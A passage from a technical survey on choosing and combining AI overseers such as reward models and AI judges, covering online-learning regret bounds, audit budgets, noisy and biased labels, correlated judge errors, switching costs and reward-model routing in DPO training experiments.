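Without random draws, the learner needs another reason to release disputed answers. One simple method is to count how often it has overruled each overseer that wanted to release an answer. When an overseer's count reaches √T, or 100 in the running example, the learner releases the answer that overseer supports. Chase and Mehalel develop a smoother version with exponential weights, but its mistake bound is of order √(T(k + ln K)). For k = 500 this is about 2,240, ignoring constant factors, compared with 500 plus about 144 for the randomized bound. They prove that no deterministic method can improve on this order when there are at least as many overseers as rounds, but that result doesn't cover a panel of eight.

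A company that keeps its blocked answers doesn't need any of this, because it can audit a random sample of them without releasing any. The problem then becomes label-efficient prediction again. Auditing even 1% of the blocked answers would uncover about ten of A's 1,000 wrong blocks.

### What each decision reveals

Full information, bandit feedback and apple tasting are all special cases of feedback graphs, which Mannor and Shamir introduced in 2011. The graph has one point for each option and an arrow from X to Y if choosing X reveals the loss of Y. In a bandit problem, the only arrows lead from each option back to itself. Alon and colleagues showed in 2015 that the graph determines how fast the best possible regret grows with T.

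| Condition on the graph | Regret grows like | Example from oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Every option reveals its own loss or has its loss revealed by every other option | √T | Released answers get labels, blocked ones don't |
| Something reveals every option's loss, but the condition above fails | T^(2/3) | Only sending an answer to a specialist shows what was right, and this counts as a loss |
| Nothing reveals the loss of some option | T | Refusals drive users away, and the company can't measure it |

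In the second example, the company can release an answer, block it or send it to a specialist. Suppose that each use of the specialist adds at most one point of loss, and that the learner sends about m answers, chosen at random. The regret is then at most m + T√(2 ln K / m). In the running example, this bound is smallest when m is about 470, where it equals 1,411. With ten times as many answers, it grows 4.6-fold, while a √T bound grows 3.2-fold. *Prediction Learning and Games* includes a lower bound of order T^(2/3) for exactly this structure, so no other way of choosing which answers to send would improve the rate in the worst case.

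This problem differs from label-efficient prediction only in that each audit adds to the regret instead of coming out of a separate budget. Reducing the regret added by each use of the specialist therefore lowers the bound, but less than proportionally. If each use adds 0.1 instead of 1, the bound falls to about 655.

In the third example, regret can grow in proportion to T because the learner can't tell whether refusals are harmless or harmful. A similar problem arises when audits are too coarse. Suppose the overseers sort answers into acceptable ones, honest mistakes and deliberate deceptions, but auditors can only say whether an answer is acceptable. The company can't learn from any number of these audits which overseer is better at telling mistakes from deceptions, so it needs a different kind of evidence.

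### Late labels

A complaint may take weeks to arrive. Joulani and colleagues (2013) found that the harm from a delay depends heavily on whether losses are random or adversarial, as in the bounds for HedgeSpec. If losses are random and labels arrive 100 rounds late, Hedge's bound would rise from 102 to about 202.

For adversarial losses, one can run 101 copies of Hedge in rotation. Each copy handles every 101st answer, so its label arrives before the copy's next turn. But each copy learns from only about 99 answers, so its regret can be as high as 10, and the total can reach 1,025. An adversary can cause damage on this scale by keeping the losses constant for about 100 rounds and then changing them, so that the learner finds out which overseer was good only after that information is out of date. Ordinary screening is usually closer to the random case, so a delay of a few hundred answers should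 matter little over 10,000.

Delay matters more when its length depends on the label. Bad answers eventually produce complaints, but good ones often produce no feedback. If the learner counts every answer without a complaint as good from the first day, lenient overseers look better than they are, and if it updates only when a complaint arrives, strict overseers look better than they are. The company can avoid both errors by setting a waiting period, say 30 days, and updating the weights for each answer only when that period ends.

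### Random errors and shared biases

Suppose that the auditors get a share r of labels wrong at random, whatever the item and whatever the overseers said. An overseer with a true error rate of e then appears to have an error rate of

r + (1 − 2r)e

With r = 0.2, overseers that err on 5% and 15% of answers appear to err on 23% and 29%. Their order is unchanged, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. Hedge's bound still applies to the noisy losses, so regret measured against the correct answers is at most that bound divided by 1 − 2r. For 500 audits, the tighter bound rises from 456 to 760. To bring it back to 456, the company needs 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many audits, or 2.8 times.

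Noise does more harm to methods that rely on an overseer being nearly perfect. With r = 0.2, even a perfect overseer appears to err on a fifth of the answers, so the better bounds for small L* no longer help. A learner that drops overseers at their first apparent error would soon drop the perfect one.

Biased labels can make the worse overseer look better. Suppose 10% of answers are harmful. Overseer A blocks all of them and 5% of the harmless ones, for an error rate of 4.5%. Overseer B approves everything and errs on 10%. Suppose also that the auditors miss 30% of the harmful answers and make no other mistakes. Each time they miss one, their label counts A's correct block as an error and B's wrong approval as correct. A then appears to err on 7.5% of answers and B on 7%. Any learner with enough of these labels will settle on B and make 1,000 errors instead of 450 over 10,000 answers. The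 company can detect the problem only with better labels, for instance by having more careful auditors check a sample of the first auditors' work.

On some tasks, even experts only partly agree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to rate 135 research proposals written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers rated each proposal on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

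Before discussion, they agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone didn't help. Agreement afterwards was 49% overall, and reached 68% only for judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that the more confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate agreement on these 92 pairs at 77%. A stricter comparison, limited to the 50 pairs for which another single researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83%.

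These percentages imply a noise level if we assume that each pair has a right answer and that the researchers err independently and equally often. Two people who each err with probability r agree with probability (1 − r)² + r², so 68% agreement corresponds to r = 0.20 and 77% to r = 0.13. If r = 0.13, a perfect overseer would match 87% of the labels. The best AI model in the study, Claude Fable 5, matched 60%, which corresponds to a true accuracy of about 64%. The researchers' errors probably aren't independent, so these figures are rough.

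Filtering for confidence would discard most of the labels the company had paid for, since only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion involved strong confidence. The remaining items are also the clearer ones, and the best overseer on clear cases may not be the best on difficult ones. Ninety-two labels are also too few to rank a panel of eight unless the differences are large, because Baig and colleagues put the uncertainty for each model at about ten percentage points either way.

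The study also found that several models relied too heavily on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on proposals written for the same question, though this is based on only 18 pairs. If a company used one of these models to produce reference labels for this task, overseers with the same bias would gain weight because of it.

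### Getting more from a few labels

Cheap labels from an AI judge can still be useful if the company corrects them with a few human ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for ranking chatbots, where human comparisons are too scarce to rank models with much certainty. Arena ranks models by human votes, and on its October 2026 mathematics leaderboard, the data for the top model were consistent with any rank from 1 to 29.

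Applied to an overseer's error rate, the estimate has two parts:

λ × (average loss against the AI judge's labels, all answers) + average of (true loss − λ × loss against the AI judge's labels), audited answers

The second part removes the judge's bias for any value of λ. This matters most if the judge is also on the panel, because it would otherwise get a perfect score against its own labels. But a poorly chosen λ can make the estimate noisier than one based on the audits alone. Suppose an overseer errs on 5% of answers and the judge mislabels 10%, independently of the overseer's errors. With λ = 1, the estimate has nearly twice the variance of the audits-only estimate. With the best value, about 0.32, the variance is a quarter lower than audits alone would give, the same reduction as from about a third more audits.

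Sargent and colleagues estimate the best weights from the data and prove that, in large samples, using the judge with these weights never increases the variance. In synthetic experiments, the method reduced evaluation costs by up to 53% at the same precision. They also prove that if the judge is imperfect, some human comparisons must still be sampled at random.

Ahn's AGORA, which needs no labels at all, uses a model from the theory of educational testing. If an item has an unknown quality θ, a judge gives it a rating of at least k with probability

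1 / (1 + exp(−(αθ − βₖ)))

Here α measures how strongly the judge's ratings follow quality, and the thresholds βₖ describe how strict the judge is. The algorithm alternates between estimating each item's quality from the ratings and re-estimating each judge's α and thresholds. A judge's influence on the final score is roughly proportional to α², so a judge that rates at random has almost none. On a five-point scale, the model has five parameters per judge for each dimension of quality, while the older Dawid–Skene method has 20. AGORA can work with few items because it has fewer parameters to estimate.

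Ahn tested AGORA on 100 random panels of five judges, using human ratings only to check the results. These are the rank correlations with the human ratings when only 50 items were available:

| Method | News summaries | Dialogue | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.518 | 0.715 | 0.441 |
| Average without the extreme ratings | 0.536 | 0.718 | 0.439 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 | 0.702 | 0.420 |
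| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.728 | 0.450 |

The gains are consistent but small. AGORA beat the plain average in at least 95% of the panels on each benchmark, but dropping the extreme ratings achieved two thirds of its gain on news summaries. AGORA is also still vulnerable to shared biases. A later section discusses panels with no audits, where these biases matter even more.

A company with some audits can limit this risk by using AGORA only to set the starting weights. Suppose it gives half the weight to the overseer that AGORA rates highest, shares the rest among the other seven, and then runs Hedge on 500 random audits. If AGORA picked the best overseer, the regret bound falls from 456 to 263. If it picked the wrong one, the bound rises to 633, but the audits can still correct the mistake.

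## Is it worth running every overseer?

Running all eight overseers on one answer takes eight calls, where a call is one run of one overseer on one item. To guarantee an average regret of at most 0.05, the bounds require 416 rounds with full information and 13,308 with bandit feedback. A learner that runs the whole panel therefore needs about 3,300 calls, and one that runs only the overseer it follows needs about 13,300. Running the whole panel thus takes no more calls while the learner is still finding out which overseer to trust. If the company keeps running all eight after the weights have settled, most of the calls are wasted because they change neither the decision nor the weights.

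Part of this fourfold difference comes from the looser proof for EXP3. The method by Seldin and colleagues for asking M of the K overseers allows a fairer comparison, because one proof covers every value of M. As with the extra readings by human reviewers, the learner also scores M − 1 overseers drawn at random. For K = 8 and an average regret of 0.05, the bound gives:

| Overseers run per round (M) | Rounds, with one label each | Calls |
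|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,308 | 13,308 |
| 2 | 6,654 | 13,308 |
| 4 | 3,327 | 13,308 |
| 8 | 1,664 | 13,308 |

Every row uses the same number of calls, but scoring all eight overseers takes an eighth as many labels as scoring one.

*Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*, a 2014 paper on the same problem, proves that no method can do much better in the worst case. Latypov, Suvorikova and colleagues (2026), in *UCB-Type Algorithm for Budget-Constrained Expert Learning*, report that the best achievable regret is on the order of the larger of √(KT/M) and √(T ln K). With eight overseers, √(T ln K) is larger once M reaches about four, so running more than four can improve the regret only by a constant factor.

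### Running the whole panel only on audited answers

A learner that follows one overseer doesn't need the other seven verdicts to make its decision, and it can't score them without a label. This suggests a design that uses less compute by running fewer overseers.

1. For each answer, draw one overseer according to the weights and follow its verdict.
2. Audit the answer with probability p. If there is an audit, run the other K − 1 overseers on the stored answer.
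3. Use the label to score all K overseers and update the weights, as in the previous section.

The company makes 1 + p(K − 1) calls per round on average, or 1.35 for K = 8 and p = 0.05. The regret bound is the same as if the company ran all eight overseers on every answer, because it skips verdicts only on answers without labels. The costs below assume made-up prices of $0.01 for a call and $2 for a label.

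| Design | Calls | Labels | Regret bound | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight on every answer, all audited | 80,000 | 10,000 | 102 | $20,800 |
| All eight on every answer, 5% audited | 80,000 | 500 | 456 | $1,800 |
| One on every answer, all eight on the audited 5% | 13,500 | 500 | 456 | $1,135 |
| One on every answer, all audited | 10,000 | 10,000 | 577 | $20,100 |

At these prices, the last design makes little sense. A company that has paid $2 for a label can score the other seven overseers for another seven cents. The third design costs about an eighteenth as much as the fourth. Its regret may not be lower, since the simpler proof would give the third design a bound of 912.

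If the items are similar throughout, the company can also do most of its audits early. Auditing the first 400 answers and 2% of the rest takes about 590 labels and 14,100 calls, and the learner gets most of its information before making many decisions. Later audits are still useful because a developer may update one of the overseers, or users may start asking different questions.

A learner that votes or averages can't run only some of the overseers, because it needs every overseer's verdict on every answer. Averaging probabilities has a regret bound of only 4.2 in squared error, but it takes 80,000 calls. Castro and colleagues' method for choosing audits also needs the whole panel on every answer, since it depends on how the overseers' weight is divided.

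EXP4 needs every verdict too, and a learner that asks only some of the overseers can gain little from asking several instead of one. Kale (2014), in *Multiarmed Bandits With Limited Expert Advice*, studied learners that ask M of K overseers and see only the loss of the decision they take. With A possible decisions and T rounds, the best achievable regret is of order √(min(A, M) × KT/M), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the overseers sort answers into five policy categories, asking up to five of them gives regret of the same order as asking one. If they only approve or reject, the bound starts to improve when the learner asks a third overseer.

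### How many audits are worth their price

When calls and labels have a price, a company can add that price to the regret and minimize the total, as with the specialist in the previous section. Let C be the cost of one audit, including the additional verdicts, as a fraction of the cost of a wrong decision. Under the cheap design, the total is at most

C p T + √(T ln K / (2p))

where the first term is the spending on audits and the second is the regret bound. The total is smallest when the company spends half as much on audits as the regret bound, at

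p = (ln K / (8 T C²))^(1/3)

and it then equals 1.5 × (C ln K)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

If an audit costs as much as a wrong decision, the best share of answers to audit in the running example is 3.0%, or 296 audits, and the total cost is equivalent to 889 wrong decisions. Auditing 5% is best when an audit costs a little under half as much as a wrong decision. With a million answers instead of 10,000, and an audit again costing as much as a wrong decision, the best share falls to 0.6%, although the number of audits rises to about 6,400.

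*Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014) covers the case where the learner pays c for each loss it observes, including its own. Regret and payments together are at most of order (cK ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √(T ln K), which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. The factor K appears because the learner pays for each overseer's loss separately. If the label accounts for most of the cost, C hardly changes when the panel grows. But routing raises the total, because the learner has to pay to learn about each kind of item. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) shows that with d separate kinds, K becomes Kd in the main term.

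### Overseers that are still learning

So far, each overseer's way of judging has been fixed. But a company may fine-tune its reward models on new labels as they arrive, and training all eight after every label could cost more than running them. Latypov and colleagues address this with M-LCB, which trains at most M overseers per round.

M-LCB makes an optimistic estimate of how low each overseer's loss could get by taking its average loss so far and subtracting one allowance for chance and another for what the overseer can still learn. It trains the M overseers with the lowest optimistic estimates and follows whichever of them has the lowest pessimistic estimate. Suppose overseer A has an average loss of 0.20 after 100 updates, B has 0.30 after 16, and the allowance for learning after n updates is 1/√n. Leaving chance aside, the optimistic estimates are 0.10 for A and 0.05 for B. If M is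 2 and the other six overseers have higher optimistic estimates, the learner trains both A and B. It follows A, which has the lower pessimistic estimate, while B gets more training because it could still overtake A.

For typical training methods, the regret is of order √(KT/M), ignoring logarithmic factors. This is the same order as for overseers that don't change, even though regret is measured against the best overseer once fully trained. The guarantee assumes that items are drawn independently from one distribution, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that changes in response to its overseers.

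### The cost of switching

Switching overseers between answers can add overhead, such as loading a large model into memory. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a small server that stores only a few prediction models and must download any replacement.

With full information, switching costs do little harm. Shrinking Dartboard (Geulen et al., 2010) keeps the current overseer with probability exp(−η × its loss) and otherwise draws a new one from the updated weights. In any round, each overseer's probability is the same as under Hedge, so the expected loss is also the same. In the running example, the learner never switches after a correct verdict, and after an error it draws again with a probability of 4%. If the best overseer errs on 5% of answers, the learner draws again at most about 25 times on average. Even if each switch adds as much loss as a wrong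 decision, the bound rises only from 102 to about 127.

With bandit feedback, the harm is much greater. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2014), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, proved that the regret of any method can be of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, when each switch adds one unit of loss. In their hard case, the losses of all the overseers drift up and down together, and one overseer is always slightly better than the rest. A learner that stays with one overseer sees the drift but can't tell whether its overseer is the best one. To find out, it has to compare losses just before and just after a switch, and each switch adds to its loss. They also showed that any bandit method with regret of order √T can be made to switch in nearly a constant share of rounds.

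A simple remedy is to divide the rounds into blocks of B answers and use EXP3 to choose one overseer to follow throughout each block. The regret plus switching costs is at most √(2 T B K ln K) + sT/B, where s is the cost of a switch. If s = 1, the best block length is about 11 answers and the bound is about 2,820. If s = 0.01, blocks are unnecessary and the bound is 677. If a switch means loading a model for a few seconds, s is probably closer to 0.01, unless users are waiting.

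Gan found the exact rate, K^(1/3) T^(2/3) / log^(2/3)(2 + T/K), and showed that simple blocks are not optimal. The better method switches up to four times at random moments within each block and gives more weight to losses observed close to a switch. The rate improves too little to matter much for a panel of eight overseers.

Extra observations help more. Cheng, Zhou and Ji (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Feedback in Online Learning with Switching Costs*, considered a bandit learner that can also observe some losses of overseers it isn't following. The regret rate stays the same up to about K^(1/3) T^(2/3) extra observations, or 928 in the running example. Beyond that, the regret falls to order T√(K/B), where B is now the number of extra observations. Scoring seven more overseers on 500 answers provides 3,500 extra observations, well past the threshold.

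But these results include a switching cost only when the learner follows a different overseer, not when it scores one. Shi, Lin and Jiao point out in *Power-of-2-Arms for Adversarial Bandit Learning With Switching Costs* that earlier methods rely on free full feedback to bring the regret down to √T. If the server can hold only one model, it must also load the other seven to score them. The company can limit this loading by storing the audited answers and scoring them in batches. With ten batches of 50, it loads each overseer once per batch, for 80 loads instead of several thousand.

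### What another overseer adds

A learner that follows one overseer at a time can add a ninth with little extra computation. With 500 audits over 10,000 answers, the addition takes about 500 more calls and raises the regret bound from 456 to 469 errors. Judging by these bounds, the ninth overseer is worth adding if it makes at least 13 fewer errors on those answers than the best of the other eight. If the overseers voted on every answer instead, the ninth would take 10,000 more calls and help only if its errors differed enough from the others'.

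*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much such errors overlap. Nine AI judges from seven developers answered 1,000 questions from each of three language-inference benchmarks, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The reference label was the majority answer of 100 people. A fourth test used preference pairs from RewardBench. Kohli compared the judges' majority vote with the best single judge and with a simulation in which the judges had the same error patterns but erred independently.

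| Benchmark | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Simulated independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The title refers to a formula from survey sampling. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, their effective number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

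On MNLI, the correlation φ was 0.391, so nine judges count as 2.18 independent judges. Five count as 1.96, and no number of judges with this correlation can count as more than 1/φ, or about 2.6. The formula describes the variance of an average, so nine judges may be more or less accurate than two independent ones.

Choosing judges from different developers didn't make their errors independent. Each of the three most correlated pairs had judges from two different developers, and a panel with only the best judge from each developer had an effective number of 1.93 judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar. Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looks, since all nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI questions and were wrong on 9% of them.

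Some of the overlap probably arises because many of these questions are ambiguous, so the judges may only be disagreeing with a narrow human majority. But the effective number was still 2.67 when Kohli looked only at questions on which at least 80% of people agreed, and it was 1.99 on RewardBench, where the labels don't depend on a vote.

Weighting the votes by accuracy raised accuracy on MNLI only from 72.0% to 72.2%. The best stable method closed 11% of the gap to the simulated independent judges on one benchmark, and less on the others. Finding the best single judge also requires labels, which Hedge gets from its audits. On SNLI, 500 audits guarantee an expected accuracy within 4.7 points of the best judge's 84.2%, so a learner that selects a judge would beat the majority vote even in the worst case. On the other three benchmarks, the guarantee is too weak to show this.

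### Dropping copies and routing to specialists

A company can also use labels to decide which overseers to keep. In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) start with an empty panel and a small set of labelled items that every judge has already assessed. They use part of this set to estimate the probability of each label for every combination of verdicts, and another part to test how much each further judge would reduce the squared error. The procedure adds the judge with the largest reduction and stops when no remaining judge reduces the error by more than a threshold, usually 0.005. It then repeats the search within each kind of item and can add a specialist judge that runs only on that kind. A judge that adds nothing to the current panel counts as a copy, even if it is accurate alone.

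They compared the resulting plans with the best single judge and with a fitted model that combines the verdicts of all the judges, seven on most tasks and five on MATH-500. These are squared errors on items held out for the test, averaged over ten random splits of the data:

| Task | Best single judge | Plan | All judges, fitted model | Calls per item under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 0.218 | 0.188 | 0.180 | 3.5 |
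| JailbreakBench (safety) | 0.118 | 0.109 | 0.107 | 2.3 |
| Arena100K (human preferences) | 0.232 | 0.232 | 0.229 | 1.0 |
| RewardBench (preferences) | 0.031 | 0.029 | 0.020 | 1.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.073 | 0.068 | 0.054 | 1.7 |

On the first two tasks, the plan achieved most of the full panel's gain with at most half the calls, but it missed most of the gain on RewardBench and MATH-500. These results also qualify Kohli's, because a large panel can contain useful information that is lost in a vote but that a fitted model can partly recover. For instance, one judge may be reliable only when another disagrees with it. The plan had a higher error than the fitted model in nine of ten comparisons, mostly by a small margin, so a company that can afford every call should probably make them all.

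Zhu and colleagues also added four exact copies of one judge to the pool. The plan ignored the copies, but a method that weights all the judges by their estimated reliability counted the copied judge's mistakes five times, so its error on LLMBar rose from 0.206 to 0.286.

The choice of specialists was less stable. On LLMBar, even the most frequent pairings of a judge with a kind of item appeared in only five or six of the ten splits. Raising the threshold from 0.005 to 0.02 reduced the calls from 3.5 to 2.0 per item and slightly lowered the error, so some of the extra judges had apparently joined the panel by chance. A company with few labels should set a high threshold and treat specialists with caution.

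### Asking a stronger judge when the reward model is uncertain

Another way to save calls is to run a small overseer on everything and a large one only on difficult items. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to compare two answers and estimate its uncertainty. When the uncertainty is above a threshold, their system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and uses its verdict instead.

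The uncertainty measures how far a pair is from the reward model's training data, not how close the two answers are in quality. This makes sense because a stronger judge can help with an unfamiliar pair but helps little when the answers are about equally good.

On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain pairs to the stronger judge gave much higher accuracy than sending random pairs. The gains were larger on RM-Bench, where answers differ in style as well as correctness.

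| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The saving in time was smaller than the saving in calls because the judge took longer on uncertain pairs. Sending 42.5% of the RewardBench pairs to the judge took 609 seconds, compared with 1,113 for all of them and 107 for none.

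Xu and colleagues also used the combined system to train a language model. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the trained model's win rate was 28.1% with the reward model alone and 29.8% when the judge handled 18% of the comparisons. When the judge handled a similar share chosen at random, the win rate was 28.5%. These differences are small, and much smaller than the accuracy gains on RM-Bench.

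The threshold was fixed in advance, but a company could learn it with Hedge by treating eight candidate thresholds as eight overseers. On each audited item, it would run both the reward model and the judge. Their verdicts and the reward model's uncertainty show what the decision would have been under each threshold, so one label is enough to score all eight. The loss should include the price of the judge's call, or Hedge would tend to favor the threshold that calls the judge most often. The audits must also include items on which the reward model is confident, or the company won't find out whether that confidence is misplaced.

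### Choosing among auditors with different prices

People who provide labels can also differ in price and reliability. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns what people value by asking teachers to compare two items. At each step, the system either acts on what it knows or pays a teacher for a comparison. A teacher's preferences follow the formula given earlier for reward models, with each score replaced by the item's value times β, the teacher's reliability. A teacher with β = 0 answers at random, and one with a very high β is almost always right. Even an unreliable teacher seldom errs when one item is much better than the other.

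This lets us estimate what an expert is worth. A teacher with β = 1 errs on 27% of comparisons when the values differ by 1. An infallible expert is then worth up to 4.7 times the teacher's price, by the earlier formula for noisy labels, 1/(1 − 2r)². When the values differ by 3, the same teacher errs on only 5%, and the expert is worth about 1.2 times as much. Experts should therefore get the close comparisons, if the company can tell in advance which ones are close.

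Freedman and colleagues' method, Active Teacher Selection, maintains probabilities for the unknown quantities and plans several steps ahead to decide when to ask a teacher and which one to ask. In a simulated task of recommending research papers, it did better than methods that ask questions only during a fixed initial period and versions that don't choose a specific teacher. The problems were small enough to compute these probabilities precisely, which would be impossible for a large reward model. The method also assumes that the teachers share the same values and differ only in how reliably they report them. If two auditors disagree about what makes an answer acceptable, choosing the more consistent one doesn't settle which is right.

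## What have experiments with reward models and AI judges found?

In the main experiments so far, learning which reward model to follow has worked better than choosing one at random. Its advantage over the best single reward model is smaller and doesn't appear in every study. None of these experiments compares Hedge with a bandit method on equal terms, so the regret bounds remain largely untested for overseers.

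Most of the experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains a chatbot on pairs of answers, A and B, with a label for the preferred one. In these experiments, the chatbot writes both answers and a reward model supplies the label. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other, while a fixed reference model, usually an earlier copy of the chatbot, limits how far the chatbot drifts. Each answer's log-ratio is the logarithm of the chatbot's probability of giving that answer divided by the reference model's probability. The loss depends on u, which is the difference between the two log-ratios, A's minus B's, multiplied by a constant that sets the strength of the limit. The loss is ln(1 + exp(−u)) if the label favours A and ln(1 + exp(u)) if it favours B. When the reference model is a copy of the chatbot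 made just before training, u starts at 0 and the loss starts at 0.693 for either label.

### LASeR: one reward model per batch

Nguyen and colleagues trained the language model Llama-3-8B with labels from four reward models of 7 billion parameters each. Their system, LASeR, uses LinUCB to choose one reward model for each batch of 16 prompts. The bandit's reward is the negative of the training loss on that batch, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They trained and tested separately on StrategyQA (common-sense questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects). These are the percentages of correct answers after training:

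| Source of the labels | StrategyQA | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model per batch, EXP3 | 85.58 | 75.04 | 68.56 | 76.39 |
| One reward model per batch, LinUCB | 85.96 | 74.75 | 68.24 | 76.32 |
| Pairs on which the four agree most | 84.03 | 73.85 | 68.35 | 75.41 |
| Best fixed reward model (Qwen1.5-7B-Chat) | 84.79 | 73.07 | 67.53 | 75.13 |
| One reward model per batch, at random | 84.37 | 71.99 | 67.85 | 74.74 |
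| Average score, multiplicative weights | 83.25 | 72.04 | 66.85 | 74.05 |
| Average score, equal weights | 82.96 | 70.94 | 67.04 | 73.65 |

Training took 5.9 hours on average with LinUCB and 6.3 with EXP3. On GSM8K, averaging the scores of all four reward models took about twice as long as LASeR. NeuralUCB, a neural bandit, reached an average of 76.8 but took 10.3 hours.

Most of these results come from single runs. Nguyen and colleagues repeated three methods with five random seeds each. LASeR with LinUCB averaged 76.4, the agreement method, which uses the pairs with most agreement, averaged 75.3, and Zephyr-7B-Alpha, the reward model with the best leaderboard score, averaged 74.8. On MMLU, LASeR led the agreement method by 0.25 points, with standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.44 between seeds. The lead was clearer on the other two tasks, though on StrategyQA it was about ten of the 556 test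 questions. They did not repeat the ensemble with multiplicative weights.

EXP3 ignores the prompts and still did as well as LinUCB. Each run covered only one kind of task, so there was probably little to gain from matching reward models to prompts. LinUCB also had to estimate 4,096 coefficients for each reward model, one for each number it used to describe a batch, but a run on GSM8K had only about 4,200 batches.

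EXP3 beat the best fixed reward model by 1.3 points, which is more surprising because it is only guaranteed not to do much worse. The chatbot may have benefited from labels from several reward models, perhaps because any one model's flaws are then harder to exploit. But mixing reward models alone doesn't explain the result, because random choice did worse than Qwen.

Nguyen and colleagues also increased the number of reward models from four to eight, and LASeR's accuracy hardly changed. EXP3's worst-case regret bound rises by 73% with this increase, so it was a poor guide to the actual effect of adding models.

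### Averaging scores or choosing a model

LASeR scored 2.3 points higher than the ensemble with multiplicative weights, but this does not by itself show that bandit methods are better than Hedge, because the ensemble averages the scores of all four reward models while LASeR uses one at a time. About half of the difference appears even without learning, since choosing a model at random scored 1.1 points more than averaging with equal weights. This comparison is rough, because random choice needed 25 passes through the data to converge and the ensembles needed 10.

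Each reward model's score is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the answer, and the scale of these scores can differ greatly between models. When the scores are averaged, a model with widely spread scores can dominate the result even if it is inaccurate. The agreement method avoids this by comparing rankings, and it scored 1.8 points more than the equal-weight average without learning any weights. A version of Hedge that draws one reward model per batch would also avoid the problem, but the study doesn't include one.

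Averaging didn't always do worse than random choice. On WildChat, a collection of real requests to chatbots, GPT-4o compared answers from models trained in different ways. LASeR won 68% of comparisons against the ensemble with multiplicative weights and 78% against random choice. This suggests that the ensemble was better than random choice, although win rates against a common opponent don't prove it.

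### BayesianRouter: a replay with known labels

Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, measured how often the chosen reward model was right, which a chatbot's test scores don't show. Their system, BayesianRouter, uses Thompson sampling with a linear model to choose a reward model for each pair of answers. The prior comes from a small language model trained on 50,402 labelled pairs to predict which reward model is likely to be right on each pair.

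Wu and Lu's test used 2,939 human-labeled pairs from RewardBench 2, with the labels hidden from the learner. For each pair, the learner chose one of four reward models, and the chatbot trained on that model's label. Wu and Lu had removed all pairs on which none of the four was right, so every percentage looks somewhat better than it would with those pairs included.

| Source of the labels | Correct labels |
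|---|---|
| Random choice | 84.48% |
| LASeR | 85.54% |
| Majority vote of all four | 85.64% |
| Thompson sampling without the prior | 85.68% |
| Best fixed reward model | 87.65% |
| Offline predictions only | 87.92% |
| Thompson sampling with the prior | 88.23% |

Random choice made 93 more errors than the best fixed reward model, and Thompson sampling without the prior made about 58 more. Online learning therefore eliminated only a little over a third of the extra errors made by random choice.

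This is not surprising for a run of this length. With four reward models and 2,939 rounds, EXP3's regret bound is 181 errors, twice what random choice added. By the Lai–Robbins formula, a bandit method would need about 5,700 trials of the second-best reward model, which was right on 85.88% of pairs, to distinguish it reliably from the best, and that is nearly twice the number of pairs available. It would need only about 206 trials of the weakest, which was right on 77.61%. A learner that tried the weakest 206 times and otherwise chose at random among the other three would label about 85.7% of pairs correctly, almost exactly what Wu and Lu observed. The match is partly luck, because their learner saw training losses instead of correct labels and also used features of each pair.

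If the learner had scored all four reward models against the correct labels, Hedge would have made at most 45 extra errors, fewer than the 58 that Thompson sampling made.

Wu and Lu also ran full training without human labels and tested the chatbot on five benchmarks. LASeR and Thompson sampling without the prior both did worse than the best fixed reward model on every benchmark. Thompson sampling with the prior beat the best fixed reward model by 0.4 to 2.5 points. These results conflict with those of Nguyen and colleagues, who found LASeR clearly better than any fixed reward model. Part of the conflict may arise because Wu and Lu made only one pass through the data, which for GSM8K means about 470 batches instead of 4,200. They also report that LinUCB often settled on one reward model after a few batches.

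### Both possible losses come from one calculation

Wu and Lu treat the choice of reward model as a bandit problem because they get a label only from the reward model they chose. But a pair of answers has only two possible labels, and the DPO loss under either label can be computed from the same four probabilities, which are those the chatbot and the reference model each assign to the two answers.

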